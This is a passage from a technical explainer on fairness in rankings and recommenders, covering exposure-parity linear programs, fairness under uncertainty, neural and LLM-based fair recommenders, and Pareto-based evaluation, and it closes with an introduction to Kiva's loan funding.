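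Under the parity constraint, one optimal solution shows two lists equally often. The first list is man 1, woman 1, man 2, woman 2, man 3, woman 3, and the second is woman 1, man 1, woman 2, man 2, woman 3, man 3. The expected DCG is 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%.

This solution follows from a Lagrange multiplier, which has the same effect as adding a fixed bonus to every woman's relevance before sorting. With a bonus of 0.03, women 1, 2 and 3 tie with men 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The site can break these ties either way without changing the adjusted total, so it breaks them in the proportion that equalises exposure. As in rating prediction, parity shifts every score in a group by the same amount and preserves the order within the group.

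Closing half of the exposure gap causes a little over a third of the full loss. The loss rises more evenly than with squared error, where closing half of the gap causes only a quarter of it. The first swaps are between people whose relevances differ by 0.01, later swaps are between people who differ by 0.02, and the last are between people who differ by 0.03. The alternating list that starts with man 1 closes about half of the gap without randomising and lowers DCG by 0.16%.

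Parity lowers DCG substantially when the recorded relevances differ widely. Singh and Joachims change the women's relevances to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and note that the constraint still gives the same fair ranking, because it ignores relevance. The constraint then lowers DCG by 21%, from 2.53 to 1.99.

Equal average exposure gives each group a share of total exposure equal to its share of the items. If every relevant item is in one group and the other group keeps growing, the utility of the fair ranking approaches zero. On a lending site, a sector could increase its total exposure just by posting more requests.

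### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims also consider a disparate treatment constraint, which makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. It changes only the entries of $f$, which become $1/(n_0 U_0)$ and $-1/(n_1 U_1)$, where $U_0$ and $U_1$ are the groups' average relevances. For the six applicants, the ratio of men's to women's average exposure must be 0.81/0.78.

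| Rule | Men's exposure divided by women's | DCG | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.82 | 3.8193 | – |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 1.04 | 3.8044 | 0.39% |
| Equal exposure | 1.00 | 3.8031 | 0.42% |

The two constraints hardly differ here because the groups are almost equally relevant. If the women's relevances were instead 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, exposure proportional to relevance would require the men to have 40.5 times the women's exposure. This is impossible in a list of six, because even putting all the men first gives them only 1.82 times as much. Adding items that belong to neither group can make this possible, since the women can then be ranked lower.

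A third constraint makes expected clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance. If the chance of a click is exposure times relevance, equal exposure already gives the men 3.8% more clicks, which almost exactly satisfies this constraint. Making exposure proportional to relevance gives them nearly 8% more, because relevance then raises both their exposure and their chance of a click at a given exposure.

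Proportional exposure looks like a sensible compromise if the relevances are right. But Singh and Joachims mention in a footnote that the men's small advantage might come from 3% of employers being biased, a problem they set aside. In that case, the proportional rule still gives men extra exposure because of the bias, though far less than sorting by relevance does, whereas equal exposure gives them none.

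On real data, the choice of constraint mattered more. In a sample of 25 news articles from two sources, sorting by relevance put the smaller source's first article in fifth place. Parity moved it to first or second place. The proportional constraint changed little, because the original ranking almost satisfied it. The fair ranking under parity needed little randomness except at the top, because a longer list offers more ways to balance two groups.

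### What a single viewer sees

The constraint holds only on average over the random draw, so each employer still sees an unequal list. In both lists for the six applicants, the gender in first place gets a third more exposure than the other. Singh and Joachims recommend using a code based on the user's identity to choose the list, so that repeating a search doesn't rearrange the results. An employer who gets the list with man 1 on top therefore keeps getting it, and exposure is balanced only across employers. After 100 employers have searched, the typical remaining gap is about a tenth of the gap in a single list.

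The loss of relevance also varies between employers. When the women have relevances of 0.03 or less, the average loss is 21% of DCG, but employers who see a man first lose 11% and those who see a woman first lose 32%. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) treats this as a general risk of random rankings, which can move irrelevant items up and make a particular list worse, and proposes estimating the risk before re-ranking.

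A one-off random decision may have no later draws to balance it. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, discuss two equally good candidates who compete for one job. A coin flip gives them equal chances, but only one gets the job. If they compete many times, each wins about half the time. It is also hard to verify that a single decision was made by coin flip, whereas a long series can be tested statistically. A lending site that shows the same requests to many lenders is closer to the repeated case.

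Even a long series of rankings balances exposure only if the position weights are right. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, point out that an item that stands out from its neighbours attracts more attention than its position suggests. On a lending site, this might be a request with an unusually large photo. Because the same matrix $P$ can have several decompositions, their method can swap items between rankings to avoid lists in which one item stands out, without changing any item's chance of appearing in each position. They also extend the method to short lists that show only some of the items.

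### When relevance is uncertain

The linear program treats relevance as known, but a site has only estimates. Singh and colleagues make this uncertainty the main reason to randomise rankings. Their axiom is that item A's chance of ranking above item B should be at least as high as the chance that A is better. For example, if two products have ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars, ordering them by rating might well put the worse one first. Always ranking the 3.9-star product higher gives it the full benefit of the better position, even though its lead is small and uncertain.

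For a whole list, they require that

$$\sum_{k'=1}^{k} P_{x,k'} \;\ge\; \phi \cdot \Pr[x \text{ is among the } k \text{ best}]$$

for every item $x$ and every $k$. The number $\phi$ runs from 0, which requires nothing, to 1, which is full fairness. A site can achieve full fairness by drawing a possible relevance for each item from its estimated distribution and sorting by the draws. For values of $\phi$ in between, a linear program finds the most useful policy, since the condition is linear in $P$.

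Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a site shows a lender two of three loans with equal prominence. Loan A certainly suits the lender, and loans B and C each have an independent 50% chance of doing so. Showing A every time, with B or C chosen at random, gives an average of 1.5 suitable loans. Full fairness accounts for the possibility that B and C are both as good as A, and breaks ties at random. The site then leaves A out one time in twelve, and the average falls to 1.46. With $\phi = 0.92$, the site can show A every time and keep the average at 1.5.

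In tests on MovieLens, full fairness lowered the NDCG of 40-film lists by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. One reason the loss was small is that the films' estimated ratings came from a tenth of the data, so even the list sorted by expected rating contained many mistakes. Singh and colleagues say that the industry would consider a 2% drop substantial.

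The method was also tested in a system that recommended papers to participants of a 2020 data mining conference. Half of the people who signed up were assigned to a fair ranking, and 248 of them used it, compared with 213 who used the ordinary one. The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Users of the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, but bookmarked almost twice as many. No difference in engagement was statistically significant, but the samples were small, so this is weak evidence that the fair ranking did little to reduce engagement.

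Full fairness can greatly reduce a site's expected benefit when the site knows much less about one group. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that knows of one good majority candidate and knows that exactly one of $n$ minority candidates is slightly better, but not which one. Full fairness requires recommending each minority candidate with probability $1/n$, so with ten of them the portal's expected benefit falls by about 90%. This gives the portal a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates, whereas a portal that only maximises utility would gain almost nothing from doing so.

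*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) argues that differences between groups in how uncertain a model's predictions are are widespread and often hurt minority groups. Suppose half the loans in each of two sectors are good. In one sector the model identifies the good loans, and in the other it gives every loan a 50% chance of being good. Sorting by these predictions puts all the good loans in the first sector ahead of every loan in the second. The proposed rule instead gives relevant options in both groups the same chance of being selected, like a lottery within each group.

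Uncertainty supports randomising between applicants with estimated relevances of 0.82 and 0.79 if the estimates come from a few dozen employers, but it doesn't justify equal exposure for applicants at 0.82 and 0.03 when the data are plentiful. The randomisation also decreases as evidence accumulates, while the demographic parity constraint does not change. Someone who wants parity despite precise estimates needs another argument, such as that the estimates reflect prejudice. Singh and colleagues accept that their rule is unfair to a group if the estimated distribution is biased against it.

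### When the market guarantees every seller some exposure

A site with many users can also spread exposure by recommending different items to different people. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, show that this can leave users no worse off. If half of the users strongly prefer one of two items and half strongly prefer the other, recommending each user's favourite already gives both items equal exposure. But if all users prefer the first item, every recommendation of the second makes someone worse off. For two types of user with exactly opposite preferences, they prove that the loss to users shrinks as the mix of types approaches half and half.

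They also find that item fairness can harm new users, whose preferences the system is unsure of. In the worst case, it leads the system to recommend the items that people in general like least. This is probably because, by the system's estimates, giving such items to someone without known favourites causes no clear loss. In a test on research paper recommendations, however, fairness constraints did not on average worsen the harm from poor estimates.

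*Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tests whether fairness to producers still has little effect on relevance when each user gets several recommendations. The tests used product reviews from Amazon, film ratings from MovieLens, and SimRec, a simulated market with 1,000 consumers and 1,000 producers. Each user receives $k$ items, and every producer must appear in a minimum number of lists. A parameter $\gamma$ sets this minimum as a share of the highest possible minimum. With one recommendation per user, the guarantee had almost no effect on the average relevance of recommendations. With five, it lowered relevance, and with ten, the full guarantee lowered it by 15–25%, depending on the dataset.

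For example, suppose four lenders each have a different favourite among four loans. Loan A is the fourth lender's favourite and the other three lenders' second choice. The fourth lender's second choice is loan B. For each lender, the favourite has relevance 1, the second choice 0.8 and the other two loans 0.2. With one recommendation each, all the lenders get their favourites and every loan appears once. With two each, the best lists have a total relevance of 7.2, but loan A appears in all four and two other loans appear in only one. If every loan must appear exactly twice, two lenders have to accept a loan with relevance 0.2, and the total falls by 17% to 6.0. People's favourites are often diverse, but the same popular items recur further down their lists, and equal exposure requires replacing some of these with less relevant ones.

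The result with one recommendation per user may be partly due to MovieLens having more films (1,680) than users (943). If the test used all of them, 943 recommendations could not cover every film, so the highest possible guaranteed minimum was zero and the constraint required nothing. Amazon and SimRec have equal numbers of users and items, so they do not have this problem.

The guarantee's cost may also fall unevenly on users, so Seputis and colleagues added an objective that protects the worst-off groups of users. They grouped users by favourite film genre or product category, for instance. A group's loss $L_g$ is the average share of relevance its members lose compared with their own best $k$ items. The objective is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The system chooses the recommendations, together with a threshold $t \ge 0$, to minimise

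$$t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{(L_1 - t)_+ + \dots + (L_G - t)_+}{G} .$$

Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of groups, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to focus on the worst-off groups. At the best $t$, the objective equals the average loss among the fraction $1-\alpha$ of groups with the largest losses. If four groups lose 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%, $\alpha = 0$ gives the average of all four, 9%, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the average of the two largest, 15%. Several of the tests used $\alpha = 0.95$. The Amazon data has 18 groups, so the worst-off 5% is less than one group, and minimising the objective means minimising the largest group loss.

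CVaR made outcomes more equal across groups than maximising either average relevance or relevance for the single worst-off user. Under those two objectives, disadvantaged groups received items that were 20–40% less relevant than those shown to advantaged groups. Seputis and colleagues report that CVaR improved the worst-off group's results without much loss elsewhere.

The exact problem is much harder to solve than a linear program because an item is either in a user's list or not. On a sample of 500 users and 500 items, allowing fractional assignments and then rounding them worked about as well as solving the problem exactly. With half the full guarantee and ten items per user, users' normalised relevance was 0.95 under both methods.

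The study counts every place in a list equally, so it equalises appearances rather than exposure as defined above. It is also a simulation, with no real clicks or purchases. Moderate guarantees increased simulated sales in some tests, partly because popular items did not sell out as early. The simulated gain in sales value is less informative because Seputis and colleagues assumed that unpopular items had higher values.

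### Training with the linear program inside

When a linear program turns a finished model's scores into a fair ranking, the model has learned to predict relevance without regard to how the program will use its predictions. Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank*, object that such re-ranking assumes the true relevances are available and cannot always repair rankings built on unfair predictions.

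A common alternative adds a penalty for unequal exposure, averaged over all searches, to the training loss. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (Kotary, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2021) points out that opposite errors can then cancel. If one search favours men and another favours women by the same amount, the average gap is zero although both lists are unfair. As with other penalties, the designer also can't tell from the weight how large a gap will remain.

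Kotary and colleagues instead put the linear program inside the model. A neural network predicts a relevance score for each item, and the program turns these scores into a matrix $P$ whose exposure gaps are at most a chosen limit $\delta$. Training then minimises the regret

$$u^\top P^*(u)\, v - u^\top P^*(\hat u)\, v ,$$

where $u$ contains the true relevances, $\hat u$ the predicted ones, and $P^*$ the program's solution for each. This is the DCG lost because the program received predictions instead of the truth. An error in the scores that does not change the ranking policy adds no regret.

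The regret is hard to minimise by gradient descent because a small change in the scores usually leaves the solution unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Kotary and colleagues replace the regret with an upper bound that is convex in the scores. To find a descent direction, they solve the program once with the true relevances $u$ and once with $2\hat u - u$, and compare the two solutions. Training lowers the scores of items that the second solution places higher than the first does, and raises the scores of those it places lower. The bound is not convex in the network's parameters, so training can still end at suboptimal parameters.

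The limit on the exposure gap holds for every search, even if the predictions are poor, because equal exposure depends only on group labels and positions. Poor predictions can still lower DCG. They can also break a constraint that makes exposure proportional to relevance, because relevance is part of that constraint.

Kotary and colleagues tested the method on lists of 20 items, using German credit data and Microsoft web search data. It met the limit for every search in the test sets, which neither of two earlier penalty methods did, and achieved a higher DCG. They did not compare it with ordinary training followed by the same linear program, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training through the program. Perfect predictions would make the two approaches equivalent. The best possible DCG could be achieved even under strict limits, and Kotary and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks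 may be too easy.

List length limits the method more than training time does. With 100,000 training searches, an efficient version took 398 seconds and one pass through the data, while the better of the penalty methods took 60 seconds per pass and needed 18 passes. The number of unknowns, however, grows with the square of the list's length, and the site must solve an optimization problem for every new search. This is one reason re-rankers for loans often build their lists greedily, one item at a time.

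*Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto, 2024) reduces the computation needed for fair ranking by moving fairness from the constraints to the objective. The method sorts the groups by exposure and gives the largest weight to the group with the least. Without the fairness constraint, each step of the optimisation only has to sort the items, and the solution builds up as a mixture of the sorted lists. The site can draw a ranking directly from this mixture without decomposing a matrix. The method also handles more than two groups, for which exact equality is sometimes impossible. However, the designer can no longer set a hard limit on the exposure gap and has to choose how much weight to give fairness relative to relevance.

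## Setting the balance in neural recommenders

Kotary and colleagues solve a linear program for every search to keep the exposure gap within a fixed limit. Most neural recommenders instead add a fairness penalty to the loss, and the designer adjusts its weight. Each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the previous layer and applies a non-linear function. This lets the network learn complicated patterns but makes the loss non-convex in the parameters. For some limits on unfairness, there may then be no penalty weight that produces the best model within the limit. Even with the right weight, training may not find that model.

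### Models that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a lending site can choose between three networks that predict how many days a loan will take to fund.

| Network | MSE | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 |
| B | 102.5 | 2 |
| C | 104 | 0 |

All three are on the accuracy-fairness frontier, since none is better than another on both scores. If the site minimises the MSE plus $\lambda$ times the gap, B's total is $102.5 + 2\lambda$. That is below A's total of $100 + 4\lambda$ only if $\lambda > 1.25$, and below C's total of 104 only if $\lambda < 0.75$. No weight meets both conditions, so the site never chooses B. It chooses A for weights below 1 and C for weights above 1, so a tiny change in $\lambda$ near 1 can move the gap from 4 days to none.

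If we plot error against the gap, B lies above the straight line from A to C. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020) points out that a weighted sum can only recover points on the convex hull of the frontier, and that many fairness methods are in effect weighted sums. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) calls weighted sums viable only when the objectives and constraints are convex. That seems too strong, because a weighted sum still finds A and C, which are both on the frontier, although it misses B, the compromise between them.

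The form of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared gap and $\lambda = 0.3$, the totals are 104.8 for A, 103.7 for B and 104 for C, so the site gets B after all. But a designer who doesn't know the shape of the frontier can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the model they want.

Weighted Tchebycheff scalarization avoids the problem by minimising the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum. With equal weights, B is the best choice because its larger shortfall is 2.5, while A's gap is 4 days above the smallest and C's error is 4 above the lowest. In a three-policy example in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), this method finds all three policies on the frontier, while a weighted sum misses the one with the highest value. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects from a population of models, can also explore such frontiers.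 According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), weighted sums still dominate because evolutionary search scales poorly to large networks.

### Where training stops

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs with the same penalty weight can end at different models. Each step also uses only a small batch of data, which causes a further problem for group penalties. The MSE is an average over people, so its average over random batches is correct. The squared parity gap is not an average over people. If each batch contains $b_1$ random members of group 1 and $b_2$ of group 2, the average squared gap over batches is

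$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + \frac{V_1}{b_1} + \frac{V_2}{b_2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the groups' average predictions and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the variances within them. The extra terms push the predictions within each group together. With one person from each group per batch, this is the individual penalty of Berk and colleagues with a constant similarity weight. For the four borrowers, whose group averages are equal, the group penalty is zero but the batch version averages 0.58.

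In *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for a different goal, helping the worst-off group of items. They prove that the error from using batches grows as the batches get smaller and the number of groups increases. In their simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, smaller batches also left the model further from the optimum.

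### Searching over penalty weights

The simplest way to set the balance is to train many models with different penalty weights and keep the best. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) did this in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, released in October 2026, using DeepFM, a recommender that adds a deep network to a model of how pairs of features interact. On MovieLens-100K, they used two fairness penalties and tried all 100 combinations of ten weights for each, from 0 to 5.

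They base fairness on users' contributions to the model rather than on parity, arguing that users whose data help the model more should get recommendations at least as good as other users do. They score each user's contribution by the number of interactions, how well the model fits that user and how strongly the user changes the parameters during training, then group users by this score. One fairness measure is the rank correlation between the groups' contributions and their average NDCG, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other is the average squared difference in NDCG between users of the same group.

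If three groups, in rising order of contribution, have an NDCG of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first measure, a correlation, gives a perfect score of 1. A parity rule would count the differences as unfair. If all three groups had the same NDCG, parity would hold but the correlation would be undefined. The groups also differ from protected groups because users can change how much they contribute. Zhang and colleagues add that a low contribution should not push anyone's service below a reasonable minimum, since it may reflect limited access or a wish for privacy.

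The highest NDCG, 0.3444, came with a weight of 0.01 on differences within groups and no weight on the order of groups. High fairness weights lowered NDCG by about 5–10%, or 0.017 to 0.034, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. In the study's main tests, DeepFM without any penalty had an average NDCG of 0.336 over five runs, with a spread of 0.023. The best of 100 noisy results is also likely to be partly due to luck, which exaggerates the fall from the peak.

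### Combining gradients

An alternative to searching over weights is to change the training steps when the objectives conflict. Suppose a network has two parameters, the prediction error falls fastest in the direction $a = (3, 0)$, and the fairness penalty falls fastest in the direction $f = (-1, 1)$. A small step in direction $d$ lowers the error at the rate $a \cdot d$ and the penalty at the rate $f \cdot d$. A step along their sum, $a + f = (2, 1)$, lowers the error at a rate of 6 but raises the penalty at a rate of 1.

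| Method | Direction | Error falls at | Penalty falls at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

PCGrad removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the two directions, which here improves both objectives at the same rate. CAGrad stays close to the average direction but favours the objective that would improve least. Zhang and colleagues used MoCo, which keeps running estimates of the gradients to reduce the noise from batches.

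MGDA and MoCo aim for a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective. Reaching such a point does not settle the balance between accuracy and fairness. The most accurate network is Pareto-stationary however large its parity gap, because no small step can lower its error. Training that network further with MGDA would leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used MoCo but still had to tune two penalty weights. They did not compare MoCo with an ordinary weighted sum, so its contribution to their results is unclear.

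### Training against an adversary

Instead of computing a gap, a designer can train a second network, the adversary, to guess the group from the recommender's output. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, did this for groups of items such as film genres. Their recommender used matrix factorization, but the method also works with neural ones. If $\Theta$ are the recommender's parameters and $\Psi$ the adversary's, training solves

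$$\min_{\Theta} \max_{\Psi} \; L_{\text{rank}}(\Theta) + \lambda\, A(\Theta, \Psi),$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the ranking loss and $A$ is higher when the adversary gives the true groups a higher probability. The two networks take turns. The adversary learns to guess an item's genre from its predicted score, and then the recommender changes the scores to make guessing harder while still ranking films well. If even the best possible adversary learns nothing from the scores, the groups have identical score distributions, which is much stricter than equal averages.

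Identical score distributions still don't guarantee groups equal places in the top 15, because a score of 3 may be high for one user and low for another. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls every user's scores towards the same bell curve. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the groups' chances of reaching the top 15, divided by the mean chance. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of recommended items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that are recommended.

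| Data | F1 before | F1 after | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Yelp restaurants | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Amazon products | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The correction removed 66–85% of the disparity and lowered F1 by 4–5%. On MovieLens, science fiction films had 2.5 times as many ratings per film as horror films. The uncorrected recommender widened this gap, making science fiction films 3.7 times as likely as horror films to reach the top 15.

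Zhu and colleagues also compared the adversary with a penalty on the squared gap between group averages, after adding the same bell-curve term to both. On MovieLens data with two genres, the penalty reduced the distance between the groups' score distributions from 0.056 to 0.028, and the adversary reduced it to 0.016. On Amazon data, the penalty reduced it from 0.051 to 0.038, and the adversary reduced it to 0.008. This comparison favours the adversary because the penalty is designed to match group averages rather than whole distributions.

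An adversary can also remove too much information. Zhang and colleagues tested AFRL, an adversarial method that removes sensitive information from user vectors, on MovieLens-100K. It cut the NDCG of one neural recommender from 0.363 to 0.151, but that of DeepFM only from 0.336 to 0.323. Zhang and colleagues chose AFRL's settings using a score that includes their own fairness measures, so better settings for parity may exist.

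### One training run for five fairness levels

All these methods fix the balance during training, so reducing the gap later requires training again. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) proposes Cofair, which learns five fairness levels in one training run. It starts from the user vectors of an ordinary recommender. A shared layer extracts information used at every level, and five small networks called adapters each add an adjustment for one level. An output layer combines the shared information with the adjustment to produce the user's new vector. After training, the site's operator selects a level by choosing an adapter.

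Training minimises the ranking loss at every fairness level, plus a term for how well an adversary guesses the user's gender. This term has a larger weight at stricter levels. A further penalty applies to any user whose gender is easier to guess at a stricter level than at the one before, so that fairness improves for individuals as well as on average.

Chen and colleagues tested Cofair on MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films, and on a sample of Lastfm-360K, with 48,386 users and 36,775 music items. They built it on two basic recommenders, BPR, which uses matrix factorization, and LightGCN, which also passes information along the network of users and items. They compared it with four adversarial methods, ComFair, FairRec, FairGo and AFRL, retraining each for every fairness level. Cofair had the best trade-off curve in 15 of 16 comparisons and came second in the other.

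The next table shows Cofair's results at each level in one set of tests. The parity gap here measures how unevenly the items in top-ten lists are distributed between women and men.

| Level | Parity gap | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.2015 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.1996 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.1980 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.1987 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.1913 |

Moving from level 1 to level 4 reduces the gap by 25% and NDCG by 1.4%. Level 5 reduces the gap by another 6% but lowers NDCG by 3.7%, so level 4 looks like the better choice for most purposes. Even level 5 is far from parity. A site can't request a particular gap in advance, so it has to measure the gap at each level.

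The penalty that protects individual users also lowers accuracy. Without it, Cofair at level 5 had a gap of 0.207, nearly the same as full Cofair at level 4, and its NDCG of 0.2028 was 2% higher.

Chen and colleagues report the seconds per pass through the data and the average number of passes. Multiplying the two gives these training times in seconds.

| Data and basic recommender | Cofair | Fastest baseline | Slowest baseline |
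|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 36 | 135 | 1,105 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 83 | 141 | 1,313 |
| Lastfm-360K, BPR | 319 | 680 | 2,318 |
| Lastfm-360K, LightGCN | 989 | 623 | 5,183 |

Cofair was usually much faster, but AFRL beat it in the largest test.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than they look. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified loss without logarithms, the parity gap is at most the adversarial loss under the best possible adversary. This bound is trivial, because an adversary that always answers "50%" gives a loss of 1, and the gap between predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. Their proof contains a more useful bound, that the gap is at most the loss minus 1, but it assumes the best possible adversary, and the one in training may be worse. They also state that a stricter level never makes any user's fairness worse, but a penalty discourages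 such declines without preventing them.

### Recommenders built on language models

BigRec recommends items with a large language model, which takes the titles of items a user chose before and generates a title for the next one. Xu and colleagues added a group objective to its training, with a weight $\lambda$ on the results of the worst-off item groups. Their method, FairDual, turns this objective into a separate weight for each group's loss and updates the weights after every batch. In a test on news articles, sports articles had little exposure at first, so their weight rose during training.

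| Data | NDCG before | NDCG after | Worst-off groups before | Worst-off groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND news | 1.50 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 2.99 |
| Amazon books | 3.19 | 3.31 | 8.32 | 9.00 |
| Amazon electronics | 4.93 | 5.43 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

All figures are percentages for top-ten lists, and the last two columns give the total ranking score of the worst-off fifth of groups. Accuracy and fairness both improved. On the news data, NDCG rose as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 5 and then fell, while fairness kept rising. Xu and colleagues attribute the initial rise to correcting a bias towards popular items. Overfitting may be another reason, because they used only 1,024 training examples, as training was so resource-intensive. With so little data, a fairness term can improve accuracy on new cases, as equal predictions did for the lending site with few past loans. The initial accuracy was also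 very low, so these gains may not carry over to a well-trained recommender.

*BiFair* (2025) studies recommenders that use a language model only to represent items. It adjusts these representations together with the layer that processes them, and looks for gradient directions that benefit all item groups. It also reports the surprising result that such recommenders can be fairer than traditional ones even without a fairness correction.

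A site that rents access to a language model cannot retrain it. Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, therefore apply the penalty while the system builds each list. At every place in the list, the system chooses the item with the highest value of

$$\log p - \lambda \Delta ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives the item. The number $\Delta$ measures how far the list would then differ in meaning from the lists of similar users of another gender.

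The operator sets an acceptable rate of violations, meaning lists for which $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold, and the system adjusts $\lambda$ to meet that rate. With a target of 5%, each violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.0475 and each acceptable list lowers it by 0.0025, so one violation offsets 19 acceptable lists. Wu and He prove that the violation rate exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks towards zero as lists accumulate, provided a large enough $\lambda$ always prevents violations. This condition may fail if no acceptable item is available.

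They tested the method on MovieLens-1M with two open language models, which chose films from a supplied set. The fairness score was the average change in a list's meaning when they changed the user's stated gender and kept the viewing history the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.701 to 0.243 and NDCG from 0.402 to 0.397. With Qwen3 8B, the score fell from 0.742 to 0.474 and NDCG from 0.458 to 0.446. These are large improvements with little loss of accuracy, but the score does not measure parity between groups. If women and men have different viewing histories, a system that ignores stated gender can still give the two groups very different lists.

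*FACTER* (2025), which corrects a language model's recommendations by revising its instructions, reports results for five penalty weights. On MovieLens, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 cut fairness violations from 18 to 5 and lowered NDCG only from 0.446 to 0.445. Raising it further to 0.9 left 2 violations and lowered NDCG to 0.395. On Amazon data, NDCG was highest at a weight of 0.5. As with the convex models, the last reductions in unfairness lowered accuracy more than the first.

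### Comparing methods against an attainable frontier

If one method is more accurate and another is fairer, neither is clearly better. The simplest solution is to compare their accuracy at the same parity gap, which requires a whole curve of accuracy against parity gap for each method, ideally averaged over several runs. Some evaluations instead combine accuracy and fairness into one number, but an average of the two depends on their scales and ignores how much of each is possible on the data.

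Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, compute a Pareto frontier of fairness and relevance from the test data and measure each recommender's distance to a point on it. An early version appears in Rampisela's 2025 thesis. Fairness here means individual items appear about equally often, so the measure does not cover group parity.

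Their algorithm first gives each user the most relevant list possible, using the hidden test data. It then replaces the most frequently recommended items, one at a time, with items that appear rarely or never, and records relevance and fairness after each change. It stops when the items appear as evenly as possible. These pairs of scores form the frontier. The evaluator picks a reference point on it, usually halfway along, and computes the straight-line distance from that point to each recommender's pair of scores.

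Suppose the reference point has a relevance of 0.8 and a fairness of 0.8. Recommender X scores 0.3 on relevance and 0.9 on fairness, and recommender Y scores 0.45 and 0.6. X has the higher average (0.6 versus 0.525), but Y is closer to the reference point (a distance of 0.40 versus 0.51).

To check the algorithm, Rampisela and colleagues drew 100 samples of two to five users and four or five items from each of six datasets, and tried every possible set of recommendations. At least 93% of the computed frontiers matched the true ones exactly, and most of the others were close. They then compared 16 combinations of recommenders and re-ranking methods on the full datasets. In 29% of comparisons, the distance and the simple average disagreed about which combination was best. With artificial recommenders whose relevance ranged from zero to the maximum, they disagreed in 74%.

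These tests support the algorithm for computing the frontier more than they support the distance, because disagreement between the distance and the average does not show which measure is right. The distance is also flawed because it penalizes any departure from the reference point, even toward greater fairness or relevance. If recommender X's fairness fell from 0.9 to 0.8 with no gain in relevance, its distance would improve from 0.51 to 0.50. The frontier also assumes perfect knowledge of the test data, so for a typical recommender most of the distance may come from poor predictions rather than a poor balance.

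The linear program of Singh and Joachims could supply an exact frontier for parity of exposure between groups. An evaluator would enter the relevances from the test data, solve the program for several allowed exposure gaps, and record the highest attainable DCG for each. Two methods with different gaps could then be compared by how far each falls below the highest DCG attainable at its own gap.

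## Lender preferences on Kiva and equal predicted funding times

The lending site in the earlier examples is invented, but Kiva is real and publishes records of how quickly lenders funded each loan. Sarkar and Alvari (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms*, used these records to measure how funding times differ between sectors. They then trained models meant to predict the same average funding time for a sector as for all other loans.

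### How Kiva funds a loan

Most borrowers apply through a local organisation, usually a microfinance institution, which posts a photo, a short story and the amount needed. Lenders can contribute as little as $25, according to Kiva (2022). They get their money back if the borrower repays, but earn no interest. The local partner charges the borrower interest and keeps it.

Most partners pay the borrower before lenders have funded the request. In 2012, Kiva reported that fewer than 5% of partners waited. At that time, a loan expired if it had not raised the full amount in 30 days. Its lenders got refunds and the partner received nothing. The borrower usually had the money already, so the partner bore the loss if the borrower failed to repay. Kiva later let some partners keep whatever a loan had raised by the deadline.

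In an ordinary credit market, an unpopular borrower pays a higher interest rate. Kiva's lenders receive no interest, so their preferences instead affect how quickly they fund a loan. Jenq, Pan and Theseira (2015), in *Beauty, weight, and skin color in charitable giving*, use funding speed to measure these preferences because lenders eventually funded virtually every loan and often had more than a thousand to choose from.

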